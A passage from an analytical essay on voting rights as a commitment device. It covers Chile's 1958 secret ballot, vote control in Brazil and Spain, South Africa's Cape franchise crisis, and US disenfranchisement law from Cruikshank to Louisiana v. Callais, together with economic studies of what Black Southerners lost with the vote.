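This also explains why parties bought votes wholesale from landlords instead of paying voters one by one. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has to spend more money on capture when citizens gain the vote. Capture was cheaper in Chile, where landlords could profit from their workers' right to vote.

In May 1958 the Chilean congress replaced separate party ballots with a single official ballot that listed every candidate and that voters marked in secret. Politicians knew this would change who won seats. During the debate the Socialist senator Martones told the Conservatives that without the old electoral law his party would have 18 senators instead of nine, and theirs would have two or three.

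It is unclear why a political system that depended on controlled votes allowed the reform. Baland and Robinson think that President Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator who had returned to office in 1952 by campaigning against the established parties, wanted to disrupt those parties. He may also have owed the reform to allies who hoped to win rural votes. Baland and Robinson say that nobody seems to have studied the question properly. If they are right about Ibáñez, the reform resembles what happened in France in 1851, when a rival for power found it useful to restore voting rights that other conservatives had taken away.

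Baland and Robinson compared the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities. The table groups the municipalities by their ratio of *inquilinos* to registered voters.

| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer *inquilinos* | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
| More *inquilinos* | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Difference | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

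Before the reform, the right did much better where landlords had many dependent workers. Eight years later, most of this advantage had gone. In the province of Colchagua, where the old estates were concentrated, the right fell from 70.2 percent of the vote to 22.5 percent. Workers who had voted Conservative out of loyalty to their landlord or admiration for him would have had no reason to stop once he could not see their ballots.

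The right also lost half its vote in places with few *inquilinos*, so the new ballot was not the only cause of its decline. The Christian Democrats, a reforming Catholic party founded in 1957, rose from about 9 percent of the vote to 36 percent, and peasants had long been among their supporters. Some *inquilinos* might have moved to the new party even with the old ballot papers. The right's advantage in places with many *inquilinos* also shrank less by the election of 1961 than by 1965. Baland and Robinson expect political habits to change slowly, which would explain the delay, but the rise of the new party would explain it equally well.

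The estimated effect of the reform shrinks when each province is allowed its own trend, which removes any influence that affected a whole province at once. In some versions of this test, the effect could be due to chance. The test is hard to pass because the estates were concentrated in a few provinces, which left less variation to measure. I think the reform probably did free many votes, but 14 points is best read as an upper estimate.

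Land prices are a separate check on whether landlords controlled votes. If an estate came with votes that its owner could sell, buyers should have paid extra for it, and the extra should have vanished with the secret ballot. Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, collected monthly prices from August 1956 to December 1960. Prices had been higher in provinces with many *inquilinos*, and they fell sharply there after the reform. Baland and Robinson conclude that political control made up 25 percent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. The published version, as quoted in the economist Marc Bellemare's blog post *Land and Politics*, gives a narrower estimate, a fall of about 26 percent in areas where these ties between landlords and workers predominated.

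Part of the drop may reflect fear of what the new voters would do. In the presidential election of 1958 the socialist Salvador Allende lost by only 33,416 votes out of more than 1.2 million, and a buyer might well have paid less for an estate that a future government could divide up. The reform would also have caused that fear, but it is a separate explanation from the loss of votes to sell.

### Bosses in Brazil and Spain

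In Brazil, the law of 1881 had cut the electorate to a small minority, but rural bosses still controlled many of the voters who remained. After the republic replaced the monarchy in 1889, people called these bosses *coronéis*, or colonels, after the militia ranks many had held. A *coronel* delivered the votes of his tenants, workers and debtors to the state governor's candidates. In return, the governor let him choose the local police chief and other officials, which strengthened his hold over the same voters. Brazil made voting secret in 1932, but parties kept supplying the ballot papers for more than twenty years. Acemoglu and Robinson list Brazil, Bolivia and Colombia as countries where elites could still capture parties or threaten voters in recent times.

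In Spain the government itself arranged election results. From the 1870s the Conservatives and the Liberals took turns in office. Before each election, the monarch appointed a new government, and its interior minister negotiated with local bosses, the *caciques*, over who would win each seat. Baland and Robinson quote the historian Edward Malefakis, who wrote that in rural Andalusia "a man's job depended on his vote".

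A Liberal government restored universal male suffrage in Spain in 1890, which multiplied the electorate several times. The Conservatives took office a few weeks later and won the election of 1891. The Liberals returned to office at the end of 1892 and won the election of 1893. Governments won the elections they organised for about another two decades, although the local bosses, or *caciques*, had much less control in large cities.

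Spain comes closest to the model's extreme case, in which millions of men gain the vote and the same people go on deciding who governs. The model predicts that the *caciques* had to offer more favours or use more force after 1890 than before, but it is not clear that they did. If they did not, the new voters may have been so dependent on the *caciques* that their votes added little to the workers' side.

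### Why the secret ballot mattered

A landlord who cannot see how his workers vote cannot punish them for it, and a party has no reason to pay for votes he can no longer guarantee. He keeps his land and his power to dismiss workers, but can no longer use either to control how they vote. A rule about ballot papers could therefore matter more to Chilean workers than a wider franchise would have.

People understood this well before 1958. In a defence of voting by ballot, published in 1824 after his death, the English economist David Ricardo wrote of the dependent voter, "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord". In 1841 Lord Stanley, a leading Conservative, said that one could predict an English county election by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each of them. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who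 unified Germany, supported a wide franchise partly because he expected landlords to control the rural vote, which would offset the votes of urban workers.

A law that declares the ballot secret may not keep votes secret. German parties printed their own ballots, and in many villages a poor man could get one only from the squire's candidate. In France, until 1913, officials could sometimes tell how a man had voted from the colour, size or thickness of his ballot paper, and they passed this on to his landlord or employer. Chile formally ended open voting in 1925, but the parties' ballot papers kept votes visible until 1958.

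Baland and Robinson warn that Chile's reform may not have the same effect in other countries, because Chile had a stronger central state than most of Latin America and could enforce the new law. The reform also freed only people who were already on the register. An official ballot that voters had to read could not exclude many Chileans, because the law already barred illiterate people from voting. In the American South, where illiterate men were still on the register, a similar ballot excluded them.

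The secret ballot also hides only the vote. A landlord could still see who joined a union, went to a meeting or marched in the nearest town, and Baland and Robinson point out that he could dismiss people for any of these. In Chile, the political settlement of the 1930s included a ban on farm workers' unions, and the police sometimes helped landlords. For these workers, the vote might be the only political act a landlord could not observe.

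After Chilean landlords lost control of the rural vote, the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei won the presidency in 1964 and began to break up large estates. Allende won in 1970 and went much further, until the army overthrew him in 1973. Argentina had earlier followed a similar course. According to Baland and Robinson, men there had the vote under the constitution of 1853, but the important reform was a law passed some sixty years later to end fraud and corruption. They cite the historian Peter Smith's view that this law upset the existing political order and led to the coup of 1930.

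Neither coup had a single cause, but both fit the prediction that elites turn to repeal when the stakes rise. While Chilean landlords controlled their workers' votes, they had little reason to end elections. The decades in which Chile's franchise seemed secure therefore barely tested whether it could bind the elite, and the 15 years after the secret ballot were a much stronger test.

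## Courts, supermajority clauses and outside enforcers

Chile's congress could change the ballot law by an ordinary vote. Other voters had stronger guarantees on paper. Black men in the American South had the Fifteenth Amendment, which no state could repeal, and federal courts to apply it. African and Coloured men in the Cape Province of South Africa had an entrenched constitutional clause, which Parliament could change only by a two-thirds majority. (Coloured was the South African term for people of mixed descent.) White politicians still took the vote from both groups.

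Courts, supermajority clauses and outside enforcers address the commitment problem by giving someone other than the ruling group part of the decision. An outside enforcer is a body that can make the ruling group honour a right and does not answer to that group. The federal Supreme Court was such a body for Southern legislatures. But an enforcer needs a reason to act and a way to make officials obey. A special procedure, such as a supermajority clause, protects voters only if the ruling group cannot rewrite it.

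### The Supreme Court and the Fifteenth Amendment

In April 1873, after a disputed election, a white force attacked Black men defending the courthouse at Colfax, Louisiana, and killed dozens of them. Federal prosecutors pursued more than a hundred of the attackers under the Enforcement Acts but obtained only three convictions (Medina 2015, *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*). The Supreme Court set those aside in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) because prosecutors had not alleged in the indictments that the men interfered with the vote on account of race. It added that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, restrains states and not private persons, so a Black voter attacked by his neighbours had to rely on his state for protection.

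The Court decided *United States v. Reese* on the same day. Election inspectors in Lexington, Kentucky, had refused the vote of William Garner, a Black man who had tried to pay the local poll tax. The Court struck down the relevant sections of the Enforcement Act because they punished officials for wrongful refusals in general, while the Fifteenth Amendment bans only refusals based on race.

Both faults were in the drafting, and Congress could have fixed the statute with a few words. It did not, because Democrats had controlled the House of Representatives since 1875. The Court still allowed some federal enforcement. In *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884), it upheld the convictions of Georgia Klansmen who had beaten a Black man for voting in a congressional election, because Congress may protect elections to its own chambers.

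By the 1890s the Southern states had written their new voting rules in racially neutral language. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), a Black man indicted for murder argued that the grand jury had no Black members because jurors had to be registered voters and Mississippi's 1890 constitution kept Black men off the register. Mississippi's supreme court had already acknowledged that the drafters of that constitution used every lawful expedient to obstruct Black voting. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Williams. It said that the rules did not discriminate on their face, and that he had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had.

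That left room for a suit by a plaintiff who could describe the abuse. Jackson Giles, a Black post office janitor in Montgomery, Alabama, had voted for thirty years until the state adopted a new constitution in 1901. He sued the registrars for himself and more than five thousand others, alleging that they registered white men and refused Black men under a scheme designed for that purpose.

In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against Giles by six votes to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons, both of which assumed that Giles might be telling the truth. If the whole registration scheme was a fraud, a court that ordered the registrars to add his name would become a party to the fraud. And if most white people in Alabama were determined to keep Black men from voting, adding his name to a list would be "an empty form" unless the court was prepared to supervise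 elections there. Holmes wrote that relief had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington.

Holmes's first reason is weak, since the Court could have declared the scheme void instead of adding names to it. His second is harder to dismiss. Twenty thousand soldiers had protected Black voters only near their posts, and a federal judge had a handful of marshals. But Holmes was also treating the strength of the resistance as a reason not to act against it, and the Court had not tried any lesser remedy. Giles then sued the registrars for damages, which would have needed no supervision of elections, and lost again in 1904.

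### Why Congress did not act

Congress had already had a chance to intervene in 1890, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. That year Representative Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts introduced a bill for federal oversight of congressional elections. If enough voters in a district petitioned, federal courts would appoint supervisors to watch registration and voting, and a federal board would certify the result. The bill relied on the power the Court had upheld in *Yarbrough*. It passed the House by 155 to 149.

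Republican leaders in the Senate put a tariff bill first. Democrats then filibustered the elections bill, and in January 1891 a group of Western Republicans, who cared more about coining silver into money, joined the Democrats in setting the bill aside. These Republicans had very few Black constituents and lost nothing by abandoning it.

Mississippi's constitutional convention sat from August to November 1890, while the federal elections bill was before the Senate. Federal supervisors could have caught men who stuffed ballot boxes but could have done little for a man who had failed a state's literacy test. The bill may therefore have given Southern Democrats another reason to disenfranchise Black voters by law instead of by fraud.

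In the election of 1892 the Democrats won the presidency and both chambers of Congress for the first time since before the Civil War. In 1894 they repealed most of what remained of the Enforcement Acts, including the provisions for federal election supervisors. They needed only an ordinary majority, because the laws enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment were not entrenched as the amendment itself was.

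Republicans regained full control in 1897 and kept it until 1911, but did not restore the laws. They were winning comfortable national majorities in the North and West and no longer needed Southern votes. Bateman's *Disenfranchising Democracy* cites the political scientist Richard Valelly for the view that voting rights depend on political organisations and institutions that may not last. Valelly calls the removal of Black Southerners the largest such exclusion by an otherwise stable democracy.

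Under Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denies or in any way abridges the vote of adult male citizens, except for rebellion or other crime, loses a proportional share of its House seats. The penalty does not require proof of a racial motive, so a literacy test or a poll tax should have triggered it. A state with eight seats that kept half its men from voting would have dropped to four.

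Congress never applied the penalty, although Republican members proposed it around 1900. The amendment left enforcement to Congress, which would have had to count the excluded men and then vote to unseat some of its own members. Enslaved people had counted as three-fifths of a person when Congress allotted seats, but after abolition Black residents counted in full. White Southerners therefore elected more representatives than before the war while keeping Black men from voting.

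### The Cape franchise

The Cape Colony had a franchise without a colour bar from 1853, though property and later literacy requirements kept most Black men from voting. When Britain joined the Cape to three other colonies in 1910 to form the Union of South Africa, Cape politicians insisted on protecting this franchise. Under the South Africa Act, the Union's constitution, no law could remove Cape voters on grounds of race alone unless two-thirds of all members of both houses approved it at a joint sitting. The Act gave only one other provision the same protection, the equality of English and Afrikaans, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*.

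The clause at first protected African voters. In 1929 Prime Minister J. B. M. Hertzog, the National Party leader, asked a joint sitting to pass a bill removing them from the roll, and won a majority but not the required two-thirds. Parliament then diluted the African and Coloured vote in the Cape without amending the clause. It enfranchised white women, but no others, in 1930, and exempted white men from the property and literacy tests in 1931. African and Coloured men stayed on the roll, but their votes now carried perhaps half as much weight as before.

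Hertzog got his two-thirds majority after 1934, when most of his party merged with its main rival to form the United Party. In 1936 a joint sitting voted by 169 to 11 to move African voters in the Cape, about 11,000 men, to a separate roll on which they could elect three white members of Parliament. The procedure had worked as designed. It required a larger majority, but everyone who had to agree was white and nearly all of them answered to white voters, so agreement among the white parties was enough. One of the African voters sued, and in *Ndlwana v. Hofmeyr* (1937) the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, remarked that Parliament could now adopt whatever procedure it liked.

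A new National Party government came to power in 1948 and set out to remove Coloured voters from the common roll. This time the opposition had a strong reason to resist, because Coloured voters had helped the United Party win 12 of its 27 Cape seats. The United Party had removed African voters from the roll in 1936, but it now campaigned for the sanctity of the constitution.

The government did not have a two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by an ordinary majority in each house. The interior minister, Theophilus Dönges, said the change was necessary to prevent the collapse of white civilisation in Africa, according to South African History Online. More than 15,000 Coloured people marched through Cape Town in protest, and a group of voters went to court.

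The government's lawyers relied on *Ndlwana* and also argued that Britain had made the South African Parliament sovereign in 1931, and that a sovereign parliament cannot be bound by a procedure laid down by an earlier one. In *Harris and Others v. Minister of the Interior and Another*, decided on 20 March 1952, all five judges of the Appellate Division rejected this and overruled *Ndlwana*. They reasoned that Parliament could pass any law, but that for a law of this kind the constitution defined Parliament as the two houses sitting together with a two-thirds majority, so a bill the houses passed separately was not an act of Parliament.

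Within months the government passed a law that made Parliament a High Court with power to overturn the judges' rulings, and this court upheld the Act of 1951. In *Minister of the Interior v Harris*, also in 1952, the Appellate Division again ruled unanimously, holding that the High Court of Parliament was Parliament under another name and still lacked the required two-thirds majority.

White voters did not punish the government for this, and it won the 1953 election with a larger majority. That majority was still too small to pass the measure at joint sittings in 1953 and 1954. The National Party had 94 of the 159 members of the House of Assembly, and the Senate had 48 members. Two-thirds of the combined 207 was 138, so the party would have needed the votes of 44 senators.

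In 1955 the government of a new prime minister, Johannes Strijdom, enlarged the Senate to 89 members and changed its method of election to favour the National Party. This needed only an ordinary majority, because the constitution did not entrench the Senate's size. The party took 77 of the 89 seats. The two houses now had 248 members in total, so a two-thirds majority required 166 votes, and the party had 171.

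The government also raised the number of appeal judges hearing cases about the validity of Acts of Parliament from five to eleven. A report of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission quotes the lawyer John Dugard, who called the whole method "ingenious and devious".

Early in 1956 a joint sitting validated the Act of 1951 and repealed the clause that protected the Cape vote. Coloured voters challenged the new Senate in *Collins v. Minister of the Interior*, but ten of the eleven judges upheld it, reasoning that each step had been lawful and that the purpose did not matter. Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, argued that a Senate created to produce a two-thirds majority was not a house of Parliament in the sense the clause intended.

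Coloured men in the Cape elected four white members on a separate roll until 1970, when Parliament abolished those seats as well. It kept the other entrenched provision, the equality of English and Afrikaans. Afrikaners were the government's supporters, and English speakers were a large part of the white electorate, so no ruling party wanted to remove it.

The Cape case is stronger evidence than the American one that the vote can work as a commitment device. The supermajority clause and an independent court delayed the removal of Coloured voters by five years and forced the government to act in public, twice against unanimous judgments. But the delay could help only if someone used it to make the removal politically harder, and the voters whom the government feared at elections did not object strongly enough to do so. In Weingast's model, a constitution holds because two groups resist a breach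 together. In the Cape, the ruling party took rights from one group and kept the support of most of the other.

### Preclearance

American courts had meanwhile become more willing to act, but Southern officials could write new rules faster than judges could strike them down. After the Supreme Court ended the grandfather clause in 1915, Oklahoma passed a law that kept those already on the rolls and gave everyone else twelve days to register or lose the vote permanently. The Court did not strike down that law until 1939, in *Lane v. Wilson*.

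The Voting Rights Act of 1965 dealt with this problem directly. Congress passed it after state troopers beat civil rights marchers in Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras. By then, many Black families had moved to Northern cities, where politicians of both parties wanted their votes, so the law again had support from politicians who stood to gain from it.

The Act suspended literacy tests in the places it covered and let the federal government send examiners to register voters. Because these examiners could do the registrar's job, no court had to supervise a hostile registrar, which was the difficulty Holmes had relied on in 1903.

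Section 5 of the Act required covered places to get approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. A state or county had to satisfy the Department of Justice, or a federal court in Washington, that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or abridging the vote on account of race. The old rule stayed in force until then, so delay hurt the state or county instead of the voters, which reversed the usual position in a lawsuit.

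Medina sets out the formula in section 4, which applied to any state or county that used a test such as a literacy requirement on 1 November 1964 and where fewer than half the people of voting age were registered on that date or fewer than half voted that month. It covered Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, along with parts of four other states. Congress widened the formula in 1970 and 1975, and in 2006 extended the Act for another 25 years.

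Chief Justice John Roberts later printed registration rates for the six original states in a Supreme Court opinion.

| State | White, 1965 | Black, 1965 | White, 2004 | Black, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 69.2% | 19.3% | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| Georgia | 62.6% | 27.4% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Louisiana | 80.5% | 31.6% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Mississippi | 69.9% | 6.7% | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| South Carolina | 75.7% | 37.3% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
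| Virginia | 61.1% | 38.3% | 68.2% | 57.4% |

Most of the change in Mississippi came at once. An opinion piece, Head Topics' *Voting Rights Act Dismantling Drives Black Mississippians to Elect Scott Colom*, puts Black registration there at nearly 60 percent within four years. Preclearance cannot explain much of that early rise, because states submitted few changes for approval until the Supreme Court read the requirement broadly in 1969. The rise came from the examiners, the suspension of the tests and the volunteers who organised registration drives. Preclearance mattered more later, when it stopped officials from undoing the gains.

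### Shelby County v. Holder

Shelby County in Alabama sued after the Attorney General objected to some of its proposed voting changes. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places preclearance covered. Preclearance remained law, but without the formula it applied almost nowhere. Congress could write a new formula but has not.

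Roberts argued that the Constitution leaves elections mainly to the states and treats the states as equals, so a law that singles some of them out must be justified by current conditions. The formula used data from the 1960s and 1970s, and by 2004 a larger share of Black than white Mississippians were registered to vote. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that the figures had improved because the protection worked, and that removing it for that reason was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

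High registration figures fit both views, so the argument was about how officials would behave without supervision. Medina objects that the majority neglected the best evidence on that point. It gave one paragraph to the century after the Fifteenth Amendment, though Louisiana officials had shown in the 1890s how effectively they could disenfranchise voters with neutral rules.

Texas announced on the day of the ruling that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked. That summer, North Carolina's legislature passed a law that shortened early voting and tightened identification rules. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck it down, finding that it targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". By then, three years after the law passed, the state had held an election under most of the new rules.

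Studies disagree about how the loss of preclearance affected turnout. *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (Raze 2022) compared places that had lost preclearance with places that never had it, and found no significant fall in Black turnout relative to white. *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (Morris and Grange 2024), a report for the Brennan Center, a voting-rights organisation, used close to a billion voting records and found that the gap between white and Black turnout grew almost twice as fast in places formerly subject to preclearance as in similar places elsewhere.

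The longer period that Morris and Grange studied may explain part of the difference, since new rules take time to pass and take effect. Turnout is also an imperfect measure of a rule's effect, because a restriction can make voting harder for thousands of people while anger about it brings others to the polls. The studies do rule out a collapse in turnout like that of the 1890s.

### Louisiana v. Callais

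After 2013 most challenges relied on section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which applies nationwide but requires voters to sue. Congress amended it in 1982 to cover rules that result in unequal opportunity, whatever the legislature intended. Plaintiffs used it mainly against district maps. If a third of a state's voters are Black, and white voters consistently prefer different candidates, a legislature can spread the Black voters so thinly across six districts that their preferred candidates never win. Black voters can still vote, but the map weakens their votes, much as Leipzig's district map weakened those of Saxon socialists.

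Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), plaintiffs had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority group's candidates. If they showed this, the court then looked at all the circumstances.

In 2022, Louisiana's legislature drew one majority-Black district out of six, although about 32 percent of the population was Black. According to The Free Press' *The Supreme Court Finally Ends the Racial Districting Game*, which defends the eventual ruling, one federal court then ordered a second majority-Black district under the Voting Rights Act. The state drew one, and another federal court struck it down for sorting voters by race. On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court agreed with the second court by six votes to three.

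The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) sets out the new test. Plaintiffs must produce an alternative map that does not use race as a criterion and still meets all the state's lawful aims, including protecting incumbents and helping one party. They must show that racial groups vote differently for reasons that party loyalty cannot explain. They also need enough evidence of present-day intentional discrimination to support an inference that the state drew the lines because of race.

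Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so a law that enforces it must also target such discrimination. He pointed out that Black voters now turn out at rates similar to or higher than those of others. He also worried that parties could get around the Court's 2019 ruling that federal judges cannot hear complaints about maps drawn for party advantage. Where race and party align, a party could present such a complaint as a racial one.

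The same overlap creates the opposite danger. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a state need only say it drew its map for partisan gain to make a racial motive "nearly impossible" for plaintiffs to prove. She called section 2 "all but a dead letter" (Kagan 2026). The law professor Pamela Karlan argued in Just Security that the Court had reduced the law to a restatement of the constitutional ban on deliberate discrimination, although Congress had meant the law to go further.

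Both dangers are real, but they are not equally large in states where one party controls the legislature, draws the maps and can state its own motives. The decision also resembles *Reese* (1876), in which the Court struck down a voting law because it covered more than racial discrimination. In 2026 the Court left a voting law in force by reading it narrowly enough to stay within that limit.

An independent court answers neither to the legislatures it supervises nor to the voters it protects. According to Bloomberg Government, the decision was the third in 13 years in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act. Presidents appointed new justices over those years, and the Act's protection changed without Congress voting to repeal it.

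### After Callais

The Supreme Court issued its judgment in *Phillip Callais, et al., Applicants v. Louisiana, et al* on 4 May instead of waiting the usual month or so, over a dissent by Jackson (2026). By 29 May, the Louisiana legislature had passed a new map, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). In all, six Southern states redrew their congressional districts. The Court also let Alabama use new lines that a lower court had called "tainted by intentional race-based discrimination", according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026).

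The lower court had said that candidates favoured by Black voters would have no chance in the new Alabama district. In November the sitting Black Democrat, Shomari Figures, won it with nearly 54 percent of the vote (News From The States, *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*, 2026). Law professor Travis Crum, quoted by WashU (2026), says Republicans failed to make the gains they sought in four of the six states. He credits very high Black turnout, though it was also a strong year for Democrats nationally. NPR counts 60 Black members in the incoming House, down from 63, and attributes some of the loss to retirements and bids for other offices.

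Unlike Black Southerners after 1900, these voters were on the rolls, and a national party needed them. That can affect redistricting, as it did in Georgia. In August, a federal appeals court told a judge to reconsider his order for more majority-Black districts, and the state might have redrawn its maps. But after Democrats won the governorship and other offices, the outgoing Republican governor decided not to call the legislature back to do it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The fight over Georgia’s political maps isn’t over* (2026) reports that lawyers still disagree about which maps apply in 2028.

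In Mississippi, where Republicans control the legislature, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the state's supreme court districts diluted Black votes. The judge reheard the case after *Callais*. On 3 December 2026, before any new ruling, legislators passed new districts that, according to critics in the state senate, could make it even harder for Black voters to elect their candidates. Associated Press' *Mississippi lawmakers approve new state Supreme Court voting districts* (2026) reports that the bill's drafters wrote in it that they had drawn the lines without reference to race and, among other aims, to elect as many Republicans as possible to the court, which is officially nonpartisan.

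## What happened to other rights once the vote was gone

Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote in 1964 that the vote preserves a citizen's other basic rights. Most Black Southerners had by then lived without the vote for two generations, so their history shows what became of those other rights. They still had private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, and a claim on public services, above all schools. Some of these rights survived much better than others, depending heavily on whether powerful white people had a use for them.

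### Neighbouring counties with different voting laws

The economist Suresh Naidu made the most thorough attempt to measure what Black Southerners lost along with the vote. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders rather than whole states, because the states that restricted voting early differed from the others in their crops, soils and politics. Farmers in both counties grew similar crops and hired from the same pool of workers, but one state might have had a poll tax years before its neighbour. For each pair, Naidu compared how the two counties changed between the census years from 1870 to 1920.

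The table gives his estimates of the effect of a single poll tax or literacy test. A state with both should have seen roughly twice the effect.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Votes cast for president | Down 8 to 12% |
| Votes cast for Congress | Down 10 to 15% |
| Votes cast for governor | Down 20 to 22% |
| Black teachers per Black child | Down 10 to 23% |
| White teachers per white child | No clear change |
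| Black population | Down 3 to 4% |
| Farm value per acre | Up 3 to 4% |

Before a law passed, presidential voting followed the same trend in both counties of a pair. It then dropped in the county with the new law. Naidu also found that the secret ballot had no effect on voting, which contradicts the 2024 draft by Jones and colleagues, where ballot laws caused most of the decline in voting. The two studies use different counties and define ballot laws differently, so it remains unclear which law excluded the most people.

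During Reconstruction, Republican school officials had levied property taxes to build schools for Black children, and landowners paid much of the cost. Once Black men could not vote, politicians had little reason to keep spending the money. The fall in Black teachers per child is only a rough measure of the cut in spending, because it leaves out pay, buildings and the length of the school year, and the records are poor. The fall is clear in the census data but not in the smaller set of state school reports.

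Some elites did more than cut taxes. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020) argues that they built alliances with poorer white people to weaken the tax bureaucracy itself. A later majority that wanted to tax landowners would then have lacked the officials to do it.

Disenfranchisement also affected voting in Congress. Jones and colleagues (2012) examined twelve House votes on civil rights and suffrage. While Black Southerners could vote, congressmen from districts with larger Black populations were more likely to support their interests. After disenfranchisement, congressmen from such districts were less likely to do so.

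### What the landowners gained and the workers lost

Land values rose by more than farm output per acre, so Naidu infers that buyers were paying for lower costs, chiefly lower taxes and perhaps cheaper labour. Black families moved away, while the white population hardly changed.

He uses these two responses to estimate who won and who lost. In census records that follow individual men from 1870 to 1880, a Black man in a border county was about 0.2 percentage points less likely to leave for each extra 1 percent of growth in local farm income. If a voting law drove out 4 percent of the Black population, it was therefore about as bad for them as losing 19 percent of their income. The loss ranges from 15 to 41 percent, depending on the estimates he uses.

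The rise in land prices understates what landowners gained, because it reflects only the change's value to the smallest farmer who could afford to buy. Lower taxes were worth more to farmers with more land and equipment. After adjusting for differences in farm size, Naidu estimates that the average landowner gained 12 percent.

The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the workers' loss is a share of their yearly income and the landowners' gain is a one-time rise in their wealth. In the border counties, workers lost at least 19 million dollars a year in 1880 money. Landowners gained about 48 million once, worth about 3 million a year at the 6 percent interest rate Naidu uses. His total for the workers is probably too high, since he multiplies income per worker by the whole Black population, but even a third of it would be about twice the landowners' yearly gain.

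On these figures, Black workers could in principle have paid the landowners not to disenfranchise them, and both would have been better off. But neither side could have held the other to such a bargain, which is the commitment problem again.

A serious weakness of Naidu's estimates is that some of them depend on which counties he compares. When he uses all Southern counties instead of those on state borders, the effects on voting and schools are similar, but the rise in land values is about half as large and could be due to chance, and the fall in the Black share of the population disappears. Border counties may give the fairer comparison, but they may also exaggerate the effect, because families could escape a new law by moving a few miles into the comparison county. Naidu tested for this by pairing counties with others further from the border, and the results changed little. His estimates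 also include the effects of segregation laws and other measures that followed disenfranchisement, so they are a poor guide to the effect of the poll tax alone but a better one to what people lost when they lost political power.

### Why some Black schools stayed open

Southern governments did not close the Black schools, even though Black parents could no longer punish them at the polls. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent, J. Y. Joyner, warned against constant talk of withdrawing what little schooling Black residents had, saying there was "no surer way to drive the best of them" out of the state. Their departure would have left landowners short of workers.

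The economic historian Robert Margo argued that the schools survived because parents moved in search of better ones, which gave employers who needed labour a reason to provide them. Observers in Lowndes County, Alabama, reported that about a hundred Black farmers there had refused offers to leave because the schools were good.

Naidu's results for different kinds of county partly support this explanation. In counties with large plantations, the number of teachers for Black children rose after disenfranchisement while the number for white children fell. In the counties best suited to cotton, both fell. Some employers apparently used schools to keep their workers, but Black families could rely on these schools only as long as they were useful to someone else, and they were much worse than the schools for white children.

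### Contracts that a worker could not leave

If the freedom to leave protected Black workers, employers had a reason to restrict it, and Southern legislatures passed laws that did so. Enticement laws punished employers who hired workers already under contract to someone else. Other laws imposed heavy licence fees on agents who recruited workers for jobs in another state. Vagrancy laws made it a crime to have no job or visible means of support, so a man who quit one job before finding another could be arrested. If he could not pay the fine, the county could put him to work, and many states leased their convicts to mines and plantations.

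These laws did not all result from disenfranchisement. Naidu notes that legislatures passed labour and tenancy laws favouring landowners soon after the Democrats regained control in the 1870s, when many Black men were still voting. But Alabama tightened an important law just after its 1901 constitution removed most Black voters.

Alabama law made it a crime to accept an advance on wages intending to cheat the employer. In 1891 the state's supreme court ruled that prosecutors must prove this intention. The legislature got round the ruling in 1903 by having courts presume that a worker who left without repaying his advance had meant to cheat. Another Alabama rule prevented him from testifying about his unstated motives.

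In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at 12 dollars a month, and the company advanced him 15 dollars. He left after little more than a month, and an Alabama court fined him 30 dollars and costs. He could not pay, so he faced 136 days of hard labour.

The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 7–2 in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, does not let a state force a man to work off a debt, and that Alabama could not do this indirectly by calling his refusal fraud. Hughes said that Bailey's race had no bearing on the decision. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written the opinion against Jackson Giles in 1903, dissented because he thought a state could make breach of contract a crime.

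Bailey won where Giles had lost partly because a court could free him by refusing to uphold his conviction, while Giles needed someone to supervise hostile registrars. But the ruling had limited reach, because Georgia and Florida kept similar laws until the Court struck them down in 1942 and 1944, and a sharecropper in debt was unlikely to know his rights or find a lawyer.

Losing the vote also directly damaged other private-law rights. In Mississippi only registered voters could serve on juries, so a Black man who sued a white neighbour, or faced him in a criminal court, would find no Black jurors. According to *The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality* (Aneja and Avenancio-Leon, 2019), some Louisiana cities tied longshoremen's work, which was fairly well paid, to voter registration, which in effect excluded Black workers.

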